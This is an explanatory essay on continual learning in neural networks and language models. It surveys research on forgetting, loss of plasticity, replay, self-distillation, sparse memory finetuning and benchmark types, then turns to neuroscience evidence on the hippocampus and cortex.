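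Dohare and colleagues' remedy is continual backpropagation. Ordinary backpropagation works out how each weight contributed to an error. Continual backpropagation also gives new random weights to a tiny fraction of the least-used units at every step. Many units had become inactive during long training, and the resets supply the network with units that can still learn. This removed the loss of plasticity in the second experiment and kept performance up on the ImageNet tasks, apparently indefinitely. Weight decay, a simpler method that pulls all weights towards zero, also kept the network improving for at least 5,000 ImageNet tasks.

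Researchers disagree about how general the problem is. Infinite Faculty notes that weight decay and layer normalization, which keeps a network's internal signals at a steady scale, can greatly reduce it, and that language models already use such methods. It also mentions a suspicion that the problem comes from artificially sharp boundaries between tasks. Dohare and colleagues agree that weight decay helps, but in their tests normalization made the problem worse. They also trained a simulated ant-like robot to walk on a floor that never changed. Its performance improved for about 3 million steps of training, then collapsed, and after 20 million it was failing every attempt. That experiment had no task boundaries, although the robot's experience did change as it learned. Nobody knows how far these results apply to large language models, because a systematic test would require many training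 runs that each cost millions of dollars.

Continual backpropagation also hasn't been shown to prevent forgetting. In the image experiments, the network either kept training on the old classes or was never retested on earlier tasks. Resetting a rarely used unit could erase something the network needs only occasionally, such as how to close a client's books at the end of the year. Forgetting and loss of plasticity seem to be separate problems with different remedies, which is evidence against a single shared bottleneck.

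### What a perfect learner would have to remember

In *Optimal Continual Learning has Perfect Memory and is NP-hard*, Knoblauch, Husain and Diethe (2020) come closer than anyone else here to proving that there is a law. They ask what it would take to guarantee that a learner never forgets.

For each task, some settings of the weights work well enough, for example because they keep the loss below a chosen limit. Let S₁ be the set of settings that work for the first task, S₂ the set for the second, and so on. After t tasks, a learner that has forgotten nothing must have weights in the overlap of all these sets:

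θ ∈ S₁ ∩ S₂ ∩ … ∩ S_t

In the one-weight example, suppose that "well enough" means a loss of at most 0.125. Any weight from −0.5 to 0.5 then meets the limit for task A, and any weight from 0.5 to 1.5 meets it for task B. Only 0.5 works for both. If the limit drops to 0.1, the ranges no longer overlap, and no learner can do well enough on both tasks.

Knoblauch and colleagues prove that a learner that always finds such a point when one exists would have to solve a problem that is NP-hard in general, which means that no known method solves every case in a manageable time as the problem grows. They also prove that it would need what they call perfect memory. Roughly, it must keep a record of every relevantly different setting that still suits the old tasks, because it can't predict which of them the next task will rule out. For example, if a learner finished task A at θ = 0.2 and remembered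 only that number, it couldn't tell when task B arrived that 0.5 was still acceptable for A but 0.6 was not.

These results leave a lot of room for progress. The proof rules out an efficient learner that is perfect on every sequence of tasks, however unrelated, unless the conjecture that P ≠ NP is wrong, but we can infer little from it about how good an ordinary learner can become. Finding the shortest route through a long list of addresses is also NP-hard, yet delivery companies plan good routes every day. Real tasks also tend to have a lot in common. The definition lets researchers restrict the set of tasks or accept a higher loss, and either change might make the problem easier.

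### Replay on a small budget

According to Knoblauch and colleagues, the need for perfect memory also helps explain why replaying old examples tends to work better than penalizing changes to important weights. Examples from an old task preserve much more information about which weight values suit that task than one importance score per weight does.

Replaying a fairly small store of examples can prevent much of the forgetting, although Kirkpatrick and colleagues had considered replay impractical for large numbers of tasks because the store has to grow with them. *On-Policy Replay for Continual Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested three language models with 7 to 8 billion weights on a series of tasks. It measured backward transfer, the average change in scores on earlier tasks after a model has learned later ones, so a negative number means forgetting. One model, Qwen2.5-7B, scored −13.93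 when it trained on each task in turn. Replaying answers that the model itself had produced raised this to −2.29 with a replay budget of 1%, and to −0.65 with 10%. At 1%, forgetting was 46% lower than with carefully tuned ordinary replay.

Even −0.65 is below zero, so on average the later tasks still didn't make the model better at the earlier ones.

Replay also works for robots. *RECALL* (2026) describes models that control a robot from camera images and written instructions. Training them only on new demonstrations of how to recover from mistakes caused severe forgetting, even though the demonstrations covered situations where the models needed help. Mixing in the old demonstrations preserved what the models could already do and still improved their performance on the new tasks.

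Replay requires a company to keep the old data, but an accounting firm, for example, may have to delete a client's records when the client leaves. The general lessons its assistant learned from those records could then fade during later training.

### Larger models and flatter starting points

Pretraining and scale seem to reduce forgetting. *Simple and Scalable Strategies to Continually Pre-train Large Language Models* (2024) summarizes several studies in which networks pretrained on broad data forgot less than networks that started from random weights, and larger pretrained networks forgot less than smaller ones.

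One proposed explanation is that broad training leaves the weights in a flat region, where small changes to them raise the loss only slightly. In the one-weight example, if the loss on task A were θ²/8 instead of θ²/2, moving the weight to task B's best value would raise the loss on A by 0.125 instead of 0.5.

*Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) tested this in small models, with 20 to 150 million weights, by changing the original training to favor flat regions. When the researchers later trained 60-million-weight models on five new datasets, those that had started in flatter regions forgot less for the same amount of learning. These models had been no better at predicting text after their original training, so ordinary measures of quality would not have shown the advantage.

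However, the benefit of size may be partly an illusion. *The Importance of Being Lazy* (2025) cites research in which longer training removed it. *A Deafening Silence* (2026) found something similar in Pythia, a family of language models of many sizes. Forgetting fell from 3.1 nats in a model with 160 million weights to 0.10 in one with 12 billion. Nats measure prediction error. Forgetting of 3.1 nats means that the model gives the right next word, on a geometric average, about one twenty-second of the probability it gave before, while 0.10 means about nine-tenths. But the largest models had trained on much less new text in proportion to their size. They forgot more when trained on more, and the paper concludes that forgetting at scale is "deferred rather than absent".

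In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained Qwen 2.5 models with 3, 7 and 14 billion weights to answer chemistry questions. The larger models began with better general abilities, but all three sizes lost about as much of those abilities for a given improvement in chemistry.

### Staying close to the original model

The training method makes a clearer difference. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce answers that someone else supplied. In reinforcement learning, it writes its own answers and the training rewards the good ones. Shenfeld and colleagues compared the two methods on a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model that learned mathematics, chemistry or how to use software tools, and on a 7-billion-parameter robot model that learned to pick up a can. They tried many settings for each method to compare the best trade-offs each could achieve.

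Six standard tests of abilities such as general knowledge, programming and following instructions measured forgetting in the language model. With reinforcement learning, these scores hardly changed as the model improved at its new task. With supervised fine-tuning, the model forgot substantially as it improved, and in mathematics even small gains came with a lot of forgetting.

Their explanation is that reinforcement learning changes the model's behaviour less. They measured the change on questions from the new task with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL:

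KL = Σ_y π₀(y|x) log [π₀(y|x) / π(y|x)]

For a question x, π₀(y|x) is the probability that the original model answers y, and π(y|x) is the probability after training. The sum is over all possible answers, and the researchers averaged it over many questions.

One experiment tested the idea on a small network that classified handwritten digits as odd or even. Any even digit counted as a correct answer for an even picture, and the network had first learned to spread its answers over all five. Reinforcement learning allowed it to keep doing so. One version of supervised fine-tuning labelled every even picture 0. Those labels were also correct, but they trained the network to stop giving the other four correct answers, and it forgot more of what it had learned about pictures of clothing than it did with reinforcement learning.

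A curve based on KL divergence accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting in the digit experiment and 71% in the language models. In the digit experiment, the change in the weights, scaled by their importance much as in elastic weight consolidation, accounted for only 58%. This may be why penalizing changes to important weights works only moderately well. The weights can change a lot without affecting what the network does, and even a small change can affect it greatly.

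Reinforcement learning isn't essential for limiting forgetting, though. The network forgot even less after supervised fine-tuning on the correct labels closest to its existing answers. Nobody can work out such labels exactly for most real tasks.

*Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning* (2026) traces forgetting to individual words in the supplied answers that contradict the model's confident predictions. Leaving those words out of the training almost eliminated forgetting. But sometimes those words are what the model needs to learn. If the accounting firm changes its depreciation rule, its assistant will still confidently predict the old one, and this method would leave out the words that teach the new rule.

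*Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) cites other research from this year in which reinforcement learning caused less forgetting over a sequence of tasks with images and text. It also notes that the comparison depends on what each method trains the model to match. Shenfeld and colleagues didn't measure whether learning one new task made the next one easier.

### A few memory slots for each fact

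Another approach is to give new knowledge its own place in the network, as in the two-weight example. *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues, 2025) applies this to a language model with 1.3 billion weights. Part of one middle layer is replaced with a memory of a million slots, and the model uses only a small number of them for each word. Training then changes a few slots and leaves the rest of the model unchanged.

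The method has to avoid slots that the model needs for everything else, such as grammar. Lin and colleagues give each slot i the score

(share of the current lookups that go to slot i) × log [(N + 1) / (nᵢ + 1)]

where N is the number of batches of ordinary text they used for comparison, and nᵢ is the number of those batches in which the model used the slot. They took N = 1,000. A slot that appears in all 1,000 batches scores zero, because the logarithm of 1 is 0. For a slot that appears in only nine, the second part of the score is about 4.6. Training changes only the slots with the highest scores, 500 of them in the main experiment.

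The model then learned 1,000 trivia facts one at a time. To measure forgetting, the researchers tested it on a separate set of general-knowledge questions. Its score on these fell by 89% after ordinary training of all its weights, by 71% with LoRA, and by 11% with sparse memory. It learned the new facts equally well with all three methods. Sparse memory used a different optimizer (the procedure that turns errors into weight changes), but it also led to less forgetting when all three methods used the same one.

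Lin and colleagues describe the trade-off between learning and forgetting as "fundamental", since a model that never changes forgets nothing and one that specializes completely learns the most. Yet their method improved on the others in both learning and forgetting. Both can be true if there is a limit and current methods are still some way short of it.

*Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) added such memory layers to models after their original training. It also reports minimal forgetting, whereas ordinary training badly damaged the models' ability to solve math word problems. The best balance between retaining old abilities and learning new ones varied by task.

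These experiments are about facts, which a frozen model with a searchable store of notes can already handle. Lin and colleagues would like the method to help with skills such as programming, but they haven't tested this, or whether learning some facts helps with others.

### A model as its own teacher

The most promising results on skills come from Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*. Their method turns what a model can do with an example in its context window into something it can do without one:

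1. One copy of the model, the teacher, receives a question together with an expert's answer to it.
2. Another copy, the student, sees only the question and writes its own answer.
3. At each word of that answer, the computer compares the probabilities that the two copies give to possible next words, and shifts the student's weights towards the teacher's probabilities.

The student practises on its own answers, as in reinforcement learning, but needs no separate reward. The teacher is the same model with an expert answer to refer to. On a test of choosing the right software tool, the 7-billion-weight Qwen2.5 solved 42% of the problems alone and all of them when given the matching expert answer. With that answer, its behaviour also stayed fairly close to the original model's, differing by 0.68 nats, compared with 1.26 nats after supervised fine-tuning.

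The table gives the results for this model. Before training, it averaged 65.5 on the tests of old abilities.

| New task | New-task score before training | After supervised fine-tuning | After self-distillation | Old abilities after supervised fine-tuning | Old abilities after self-distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 32.1 | 66.2 | 70.2 | 53.4 | 64.5 |
| Software tools | 42.9 | 63.2 | 70.6 | 56.0 | 65.4 |
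| Medicine | 30.1 | 35.5 | 40.2 | 60.2 | 65.4 |

Self-distillation was better than supervised fine-tuning at both learning new skills and keeping old abilities in every row. Supervised fine-tuning also caused some drastic losses that the averages don't show. After the chemistry training, the model's instruction-following score fell from 74.3 to 35.3. Shenfeld and colleagues also trained one model on all three skills in turn. With self-distillation, it kept the earlier skills as it learned the later ones, while with supervised fine-tuning it lost each skill soon after moving on to the next.

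Larger models gained more from self-distillation. In chemistry, it did worse than supervised fine-tuning at 3 billion parameters, but about four points better at 7 billion and seven points better at 14 billion. Small models learn too little from the example in their context window to be useful teachers. This is some evidence for a shared mechanism, since better in-context learning should also make a model better at storing skills in its weights.

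The method takes about two and a half times as much computation as supervised fine-tuning and four times as long. It also works less well when a task requires a large change in behaviour. Shenfeld and colleagues found it difficult, for instance, to turn a model that answers directly into one that reasons before answering. Staying close to the original model protects old abilities but can make very different ones harder to learn.

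Later results are mixed. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) found a better balance between learning and forgetting than a standard form of reinforcement learning, but it shares researchers with the first paper. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) used a related method in which an earlier snapshot of the model serves as the teacher. The model's score on old facts stayed at 0.91, compared with 0.78 to 0.84 for methods that restrict changes to the weights, and it learned new facts about as well as models trained with those methods. But *iSDFT* (2026) cites work by Wang and colleagues in which forgetting increased over successive rounds of training even though the model was learning from its own answers.

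Shenfeld and colleagues also taught the model about natural disasters that happened after its original training, then asked questions that depended on those facts indirectly, such as which countries had needed humanitarian aid. It got 98% of these right, compared with 80% after supervised fine-tuning. This shows that the model could use new facts flexibly, but not that learning one skill helped it with another. The closest evidence for that is a rise of two or three points in its programming score after each of the three trainings. On a test of 164 problems, that is only three to five more correct answers, and the average over all the old tests didn't rise. For the model that learned three skills in a row, Shenfeld and colleagues report how well it kept each one but not whether the first two made the third easier to learn.

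## The different problems that go by the name of continual learning

Elastic weight consolidation kept Kirkpatrick and colleagues' network from forgetting earlier tasks when each new task shuffled the pixels of handwritten digits. It does hardly better than ordinary training on another test built from the same kind of digits, though researchers describe both as tests of continual learning.

### One set of digits, three questions

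In 2022, Gido van de Ven, Tinne Tuytelaars and Andreas Tolias sorted such tests into three types. Suppose a network learns the ten digits in five stages, first 0 and 1, then 2 and 3, and so on up to 8 and 9. The training pictures are the same every time. The types differ in what the network has to answer afterwards, as van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi explain in *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024):

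- In task-incremental learning, the tester says which pair a picture comes from, so the network only has to choose between, for example, 4 and 5.
- In domain-incremental learning, the network has to say whether the digit is even or odd, without knowing which pair it comes from.
- In class-incremental learning, the network has to say which of the ten digits it is.

An assistant that files receipts for our accounting firm could face all three. It might be told which client each receipt belongs to, apply the same two labels (deductible or not) to clients in new industries, or choose from a growing list of accounts.

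Hsu, Liu and colleagues (2018) ran all three versions on one small network in *Re-evaluating Continual Learning Scenarios*. The table shows the network's accuracy over all five pairs at the end of training.

| Method | Task-incremental | Domain-incremental | Class-incremental |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 93.5% | 55.2% | 19.7% |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 97.7% | 58.9% | 19.8% |
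| Simple replay | 99.4% | 95.2% | 90.8% |
| All digits together, for comparison | 99.5% | 98.6% | 97.5% |

A network that got only the last pair right would score 20% on the class-incremental test. If it guessed even or odd for the other pairs, it would score 60% on the domain-incremental test. Elastic weight consolidation scored about the same on both tests, so although it looks nearly perfect in the first column, it kept almost nothing useful from the earlier pairs in the other two.

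When the tester says which pair a digit belongs to, the network only needs to retain its ability to tell 0 from 1. In the class-incremental test, it must also tell 0 from 8, although it was never trained on both in the same stage. Elastic weight consolidation protects the weights that separated 0 from 1, which were never trained to separate 0 from 8. Replay trains the network on old and new digits together, so it can learn the difference.

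The task-incremental test is also easy to pass without any special method. Van de Ven and colleagues point out that a developer could avoid forgetting entirely by training a separate network for each task. Hsu and colleagues found that ordinary training with a simpler optimizer scored 98.0%, slightly more than elastic weight consolidation. They also found that tests with shuffled pixels were generally no harder than those with pairs of digits, and often easier.

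### What the learner may use

Papers also differ in whether their tests mark where one task ends and the next begins. Many do, and elastic weight consolidation needs this information because at the end of each task it measures which weights matter. Outside the laboratory, change may be gradual, as when a client moves its sales online over two years. Some tests imitate this by slowly changing the mixture of tasks.

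Continual learning problems also differ in whether the learner may go through the material once or many times. Researchers use single-pass tests to encourage methods that learn quickly, but a single-pass method can still be slow. *GDumb* (Prabhu, Torr and Dokania, 2020) cites GEM, which uses each new example once but solves a slow optimization problem for its updates. In one comparison, GEM took 5,238 seconds to train, while ordinary training took 105.

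The problems differ most in which resource they treat as scarce. In *Continual Learning*, Verwimp, Aljundi and colleagues (2023) examined 77 papers from four major conferences in 2022 and 2023. All but three limited how many old examples a method could store, and most allowed none. More than half never mentioned how much computation their methods needed.

This is an odd choice, because storage is cheap. Verwimp and colleagues cite an estimate that storing ImageNet costs 66 cents a month, while training a model on it once costs $500. One training run therefore costs as much as 63 years of storage. Researchers also justify the limit on privacy grounds, but deleting the examples may not be enough, since people can sometimes recover training data from the finished model.

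A learner's limits largely define the problem of continual learning. The Future Learning Collective (2022), in *Prospective Learning*, notes that a learner with unlimited storage and computing power could keep everything and retrain from scratch whenever new data arrived. Continual learning is hard only when something prevents this, and the limits differ by application. Verwimp and colleagues discuss five applications: correcting a model's mistakes, personalizing it, training it on a small device, retraining it faster, and reinforcement learning. Computation matters in all five, but storage is necessarily tight only on the small device. In reinforcement learning, experience is usually so hard to collect that researchers have little reason to throw it away.

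### A baseline that starts again every time

Prabhu, Torr and Dokania developed GDumb to find out how much the specialized methods were adding. It stores examples as they arrive and keeps the classes balanced. When the store is full and a new class appears, it discards examples from the largest class to make room. At test time, it trains a network from scratch on the stored examples. It carries over no weights, so it can't build on anything it learned before.

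GDumb still beat most of the specialized methods in the settings their designers had built them for. In a single-pass, class-incremental test with room to store 500 images of digits, it scored 91.9%, compared with 87.6% for the best of five rivals. With room for 1,000 small photographs of ten kinds of object, it scored 61.3%, compared with 49.3% for the best rival in that test. Part of the lead on photographs may come from a technique for blending training images, but Prabhu and colleagues didn't use it on the digits.

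GDumb did lose some comparisons. With a small store and the task named at test time, it scored 60.3%, while a replay method called TinyER scored 68.5%. On photographs of 100 kinds of object, when the classes arrived in 20 groups, GDumb averaged 45.2%, behind the specialized methods iCaRL, at 58.8%, and BiC, at 63.8%. When the network started with 50 classes and learned the rest one at a time, GDumb averaged 58.4%, while iCaRL fell to 44.2% and BiC to 47.1%. The main difference between these two tests was the number of classes that arrived at once, and that was enough to reverse the ranking.

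*RanDumb* (Prabhu, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) removed even more of the learning. It described each image with a fixed random formula, chosen before the system saw any data, and trained only a simple classifier on top. These random descriptions worked better than the ones that existing single-pass methods learned.

### Problems that don't come in classes

In all these tests, a network sorts things into classes. In *Continual Learning Should Move Beyond Incremental Classification* (2025), Mitchell, Alliegro and colleagues argue that researchers have relied on this set-up too much because it is simple and easy to reproduce, and they give four examples in which the usual methods have problems.

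The first is recognizing facial expressions. A common system describes a face by which of 12 muscle regions are active, so there are 2¹², or 4,096, possible combinations. With 32 regions, there would be more than 4 billion. A method like iCaRL, which stores typical examples of each class, would have far more classes than examples.

Another example is a robot arm whose hand must stay on the surface of an imaginary sphere to avoid collisions. Keeping important weights close to their old values, as elastic weight consolidation does, may not prevent a collision, because even a small change in the weights could move the hand off the sphere.

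A robot that pushes boxes faces a different problem. It should push in line with the box's center of mass, which depends on what is inside and varies continuously, so there is no point at which one task ends and another begins. If the robot has seen few boxes of a certain kind, its old way of pushing them may be poor, and preserving it would preserve the mistakes. Mitchell and colleagues conclude that some forgetting is desirable here.

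Their last example comes from the strategy game StarCraft II, where players wall off their bases against an early attack called a zergling rush. Because everybody defends against it, the attack rarely succeeds or even happens in good games, so a store of past games would contain few examples. A player has to remember what an opponent could do, which is more abstract than any stored game.

Mitchell and colleagues support these points with analysis rather than experiments, so we can't tell how often the methods would fail in practice. They suggest training models to learn what the data look like as well as which label to apply. Such a model could generate its own examples for replay, and might detect by itself when the data had changed.

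### Remembering the past or preparing for the future

Researchers can also agree on the task and disagree about which data should count. Verwimp and colleagues describe a language model trained on news from 1969 to 2017 and then updated on news from 2018 and 2019. Its prediction error, by a standard measure, fell by 10% on the new years and rose by 5% on the earlier ones. The updates made the model worse if every year counts equally, but an editor working on next week's newspaper would probably prefer the updated version.

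Prospective learning takes the editor's side and judges a learner only on the future. De Silva, Ramesh and colleagues (2024), in *Prospective Learning*, give it a formal definition. After seeing the data up to time t, the learner chooses a predictor h_s for every later time s. It should make the following as small as possible:

R_t(h) = E[ long-run average of ℓ(s, h_s(X_s), Y_s) over s > t, given the data up to t ]

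Here X_s is the input at time s, Y_s is the correct answer, ℓ is the loss and E is the expected value.

Suppose the correct answer to a question is "yes" 20% of the time on odd days and 80% of the time on even days. A learner that ignores the date and always gives the same answer will be wrong half the time, while one that says "no" on odd days and "yes" on even days will be wrong only 20% of the time. Preventing forgetting would not close this gap, because the first learner does worse by ignoring the date, not by forgetting past days.

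De Silva and colleagues report that existing continual learning algorithms failed on problems of this kind. They instead give the learner the time as an extra input. *Prospective Learning in Retrospect* (2025), a follow-up, notes that a network with this addition approaches the best possible score on certain artificial and image problems. The time input can't help when the future is unpredictable. In another of their examples, the answer switches back and forth at random, and no learner can do better than guessing about the distant future.

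Even researchers who study prospective learning use "continual learning" in two ways. De Silva and colleagues say that it "seeks to minimize past error" and treat it as an alternative to prospective learning. The Future Learning Collective had earlier defined it as remembering whatever is likely to be useful later, and counted it as one of four parts of prospective learning. The other three are built-in assumptions that narrow the search for solutions, curiosity, and an understanding of cause and effect.

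### Several problems, or convenient tests

The variety of tests may mean that continual learning is several problems, or only that researchers chose tests that were easy to run.

The digit results seem to support the first explanation. Elastic weight consolidation was nearly perfect but became almost useless when little changed except the question. Simple replay, however, lost less than nine points while storing about 1,100 images, less than 2% of the training set. Most of the difference between the three types therefore disappears if the learner can keep a few old examples, and Verwimp and colleagues' applications seldom rule that out. GDumb's results also suggest that much of the field's specialization was a response to rules the field had set for itself.

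GDumb's retraining took about a minute in one test but would cost millions of dollars for a large language model, so GDumb doesn't show that continual learning is a single problem with a simple solution.

All three types of benchmark mainly measure resistance to forgetting, which is only one of the four abilities. They don't test whether a system remembers last week's meeting, learns unfamiliar software or adapts to a manager. The differences between them are therefore weak evidence about whether all four abilities share a bottleneck. The example of odd and even days is more relevant, because a learner with perfect memory could still fail to adapt.

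### Notes, weights or both

Research on language models has dropped some of the old restrictions, since a system that saves notes about its work is already storing old data. But the research has a new division, based on where a system keeps what it learns. *Position* (2026), which argues for modular memory, says that most work on language-model agents extends the context window or builds a memory around a frozen model. It proposes combining in-context learning with changes to the weights. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) defines continual learning separately for neural networks and for agents. An agent meets the second definition if it uses experience and feedback to update its weights, the material saved in the software around the model, or both.

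Other researchers are trying to bring these approaches back together. *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026) points out that earlier surveys of language models mostly extended the old classification of ways to change weights. The paper instead sorts all methods, including notes and skill libraries, by when a capability changes, where the system keeps it and how the change happens.

A common classification doesn't show which methods work best, so *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* runs changes to prompts, weights and network design through the same sequences of tests. In its agent tests, a written playbook and supervised fine-tuning both beat the original model on task chains of every length, although success declined as the chains grew longer. Two approaches that researchers usually study separately could therefore both use experience on the same problem. But the paper says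 the field still lacks unified insights across these methods, and it defines continual learning as "increasing competence as the world changes". That definition covers almost everything in this dispute, so researchers could all adopt it and still work on different problems.

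## What brains show about the number of learning systems

People keep learning for decades without losing most of what they know, so even researchers who define continual learning differently can agree that people do it. Whether the brain uses one kind of learning or several to do this may indicate whether AI needs one discovery or several to match it, although evolution and engineers work under different limits.

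### What amnesic patients can still learn

In 1953, a surgeon treated the epilepsy of a 27-year-old man, known to scientists as H.M., by removing large parts of the hippocampus and nearby tissue on both sides of his brain. The hippocampus is a small structure deep inside the brain. H.M. kept his intelligence and older memories, but he forgot new events soon after they happened.

The psychologist Brenda Milner had H.M. trace the outline of a star while he could see it only in a mirror. Researchers usually score this task by completion time and number of errors. H.M. improved over three days, although, according to *Motor skill depends on knowledge of facts*, each day he had no memory of having done the task before.

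Other people with amnesia can learn skills too. *Procedural Learning and Memory Rehabilitation in Korsakoff's Syndrome* describes nine patients with Korsakoff's, a memory disorder that usually follows a vitamin deficiency. They learned to keep a stylus on a metal target as it went round on a turntable, and they retained the skill, as did nine people without the disorder. Valtonen, Gregory and colleagues (2014) tested a harder skill in *New Learning of Music after Bilateral Medial Temporal Lobe Damage*. Their patient, LSJ, was a skilled amateur violist before an infection destroyed almost all of her hippocampus. She got better at new pieces with practice and still played them better two weeks later, though she didn't realize she had seen them before.

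Amnesia also spares some learning that involves no movement. McClelland, McNaughton and O'Reilly (1995), in *Why There Are Complementary Learning Systems in the Hippocampus and Neocortex*, report that patients can judge whether an item follows the same hidden rules as a list they have studied as well as people without amnesia can. Seeing a word once also makes it easier for patients to complete that word from a fragment later, an effect called priming. But seeing an arbitrary pair of words once has no measurable effect on them, though it does on other people.

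Some patients keep their conscious memory but lose another kind, which suggests that conscious memory isn't simply more fragile than the rest. In 1996, Barbara Knowlton and colleagues asked people to predict rain or sunshine from cards that only made one or the other more likely. Over the first 50 attempts, amnesic patients improved about as much as healthy people but did badly on questions about the session. People with Parkinson's disease, which disrupts a group of brain structures called the basal ganglia, remembered the session well but didn't improve. A year earlier, John Gabrieli and colleagues had described M.S., who had lost part of his visual cortex to surgery. He could recognize words he had seen before, but having seen them didn't help him read them when they flashed up briefly.

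None of these tasks measures exactly one kind of learning. H.M. heard the instructions again every day, and *Motor skill depends on knowledge of facts* argues that he used this knowledge each time and then forgot using it. *Fundamental processes in sensorimotor learning* reports that conscious strategies account for over 90% of what healthy people learn in mirror tasks, judging by where they say they are aiming. *Implicit Visuomotor Adaptation Remains Limited after Several Days of Training* adds that the automatic process that corrects people's aim works against them in a mirror, even after a few days of training. It is therefore hard to say what H.M. retained. The weather task has a similar complication. In 2004, Daphna Shohamy and colleagues found that people with Parkinson's could learn a version that showed them the answer instead of making them guess first.

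Even so, the patients show that a person can lose one kind of learning and keep another. Their cases are weaker evidence about skills as complicated as our accountant's. With H.M.'s injury, she might get quicker at using the keyboard in her firm's software and still be unable to close a client's books, because she would forget what the client told her that morning.

### Why the cortex needs a partner

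McClelland and colleagues started from another odd feature of amnesia. Patients with hippocampal damage also lose memories from before the injury, but mainly recent ones, although in severe cases the loss reaches back 15 years or more. In two experiments with rats, surgery within a day of learning left the animals performing at chance, while later surgery did much less harm. Memories therefore seem to depend on the hippocampus at first and gradually become established in the neocortex, the brain's folded outer layer. Why doesn't the brain put them there in the first place?

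According to complementary learning systems theory, the brain has two learning systems, the cortex and the hippocampus. The cortex represents similar things with overlapping patterns of activity, so what a person learns about robins also applies to sparrows. Each experience changes the cortex's connections only slightly. The hippocampus stores a compressed record of each experience much faster, using a small share of its neurons and largely different ones even for similar events. During rest and sleep, it replays these records, with new memories mixed in among others, and the cortex adjusts a little each time.

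They illustrated the need for mixing with a small network that had learned facts about plants and animals. They taught it that a penguin is a bird that can swim but can't fly. When they presented the penguin over and over, the network learned about it quickly but came to treat all animals, and to some extent plants, as swimmers that can't fly. When they mixed the penguin with the old facts, the network learned about it much more slowly, with hardly any damage to what it already knew. The damage from repetition was milder than in another of McCloskey and Cohen's simulations, where a network learned a list of word pairs and then new partners for the same words, but it had the same cause.

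There is also a statistical reason for the cortex to learn slowly. A simplified version of one of their learning rules is

w ← w + ε(x − w)

where w is the network's estimate of how often birds fly, x is 1 if the latest bird flies and 0 if it doesn't, and ε is the learning rate. Suppose w is 0.9 and the next bird is a penguin. With ε = 0.5, the estimate drops to 0.45, which is badly wrong about birds in general. With ε = 0.01, it drops only to 0.891, but this leaves almost no record of the penguin.

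Some things have to be learned from a single experience. *What Learning Systems do Intelligent Agents Need?* (Kumaran, Hassabis and McClelland, 2016), an update of the theory, gives the example of an animal learning to avoid a watering hole after narrowly escaping a lion there. (Hassabis is the Google DeepMind chief who now names continual learning and memory as separate problems.) Storing such events entirely separately would avoid overwriting but limit transfer. According to the theory, the brain needs both kinds of storage because neither can perform the other's function well.

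The evidence for replay has grown since 1995. As a rat explores, certain neurons in its hippocampus fire at particular places. Later, while it rests or sleeps, those neurons fire again in sequence, about 20 times faster. Kumaran and colleagues cite studies in which rats' long-term memory was impaired when researchers disrupted the bursts of activity that carry this replay. Replay in machine learning draws on the same idea, although it usually uses exact records.

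McClelland and colleagues also mention a case of interference in living brains. The neuroscientist Michael Merzenich told them that monkeys and people who repeated one movement intensively could lose some of the fine distinctions in the part of the cortex that senses the limb, and with them control of the limb. Practising a mixture of exercises corrected the problem. This is weak evidence because it was a personal communication rather than a published study, but the pattern he described resembles the penguin simulation.

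### Rats that learned in one trial

In 2007, Dorothy Tse and colleagues reported a result that seemed to contradict the theory. They trained rats in an arena with food buried at several spots. The flavour of a pellet in the start box indicated where to dig. The rats took several weeks to learn six pairs of flavours and places, but then learned two new pairs from a single exposure to each.

The original theory implied that new memories would depend on the hippocampus for a long time. But when the researchers removed the hippocampus two days after the rats learned the new pairs, the rats still remembered them. Removing it just before the lesson severely impaired learning. In an unfamiliar arena, rats with the same experience did not learn new pairs as quickly. To learn that fast, they needed a schema, a framework of earlier knowledge that the new pairs fitted into.

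*Offline generative network reconfiguration guides insight-like accelerated learning by assimilation into schema* reports a later experiment with similar results. Rats needed an average of 16.25 sessions to learn their original pairs and 1.08 to learn replacements. During the lesson, they mostly chose among the new places at chance. They did significantly better only after sleep or rest, which fits the idea that the brain reorganizes memories offline.

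Kumaran and colleagues reply that the penguin was a misleading example because it contradicted what the network already knew. In later simulations, the same kind of network quickly learned about a new bird that flew like the others, without damaging its other knowledge, although the learning rate was as low as before. The connections already suited the new fact, so the same rule produced larger useful changes. In the updated theory, the speed of cortical learning depends on prior knowledge, and only information that conflicts with this knowledge needs to be mixed in slowly.

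This favors pretrained language models, which have learned many frameworks. An assistant that knows bookkeeping might absorb a client's new account with little interference. A new depreciation rule that contradicts the old one might cause more interference, as the penguin did.

### More than two, or fewer

The division of labour is also less clear-cut, because the hippocampus seems to help with generalization, which the original theory left to the cortex. For example, people who learn that A goes with B and that B goes with C can often work out that A and C are connected. Kumaran and colleagues suggest that the hippocampus can keep the two memories separate but activate both at once, so that one leads to the other.

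The hippocampus seems to replay rewarding events more than others, and Kumaran and colleagues propose that it also gives extra weight to anything surprising or important. A child who has met a hundred friendly dogs and one vicious one needs to remember the vicious one, but that memory would almost disappear if every encounter counted equally. Kumaran and colleagues think the same weighting might go wrong in post-traumatic stress disorder, where one terrible experience comes to dominate. In 2023, Weinan Sun and colleagues argued that the brain should transfer a memory to the cortex only to the extent that this improves its predictions, because copying accidental details could make predictions worse.

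Some memories may never leave the hippocampus. *To update or to create?* suggests that the hippocampus may go on storing the colours, sounds and other details of an event after the gist has spread elsewhere. The model in *Hebbian plasticity in parallel synaptic pathways* allows memories either to leave or to stay. They pass between pathways with different learning rates, and some stop partway. Learning speeds also vary within the hippocampus and perhaps across the cortex, and Infinite Faculty points out that changes in the brain last anywhere from milliseconds to a lifetime. Together, these observations suggest that "fast" and "slow" are two parts of a range, so the number of learning systems depends partly on how scientists divide it.

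### One algorithm throughout the cortex

The best biological argument for a single learning algorithm comes from the neuroscientist Vernon Mountcastle. In 1978, he pointed out that the neocortex has much the same structure everywhere, although different areas handle vision, hearing, movement and language. He proposed that the neocortex consists of many copies of one basic circuit, a narrow column of cells, and that areas differ mainly in what they are connected to.

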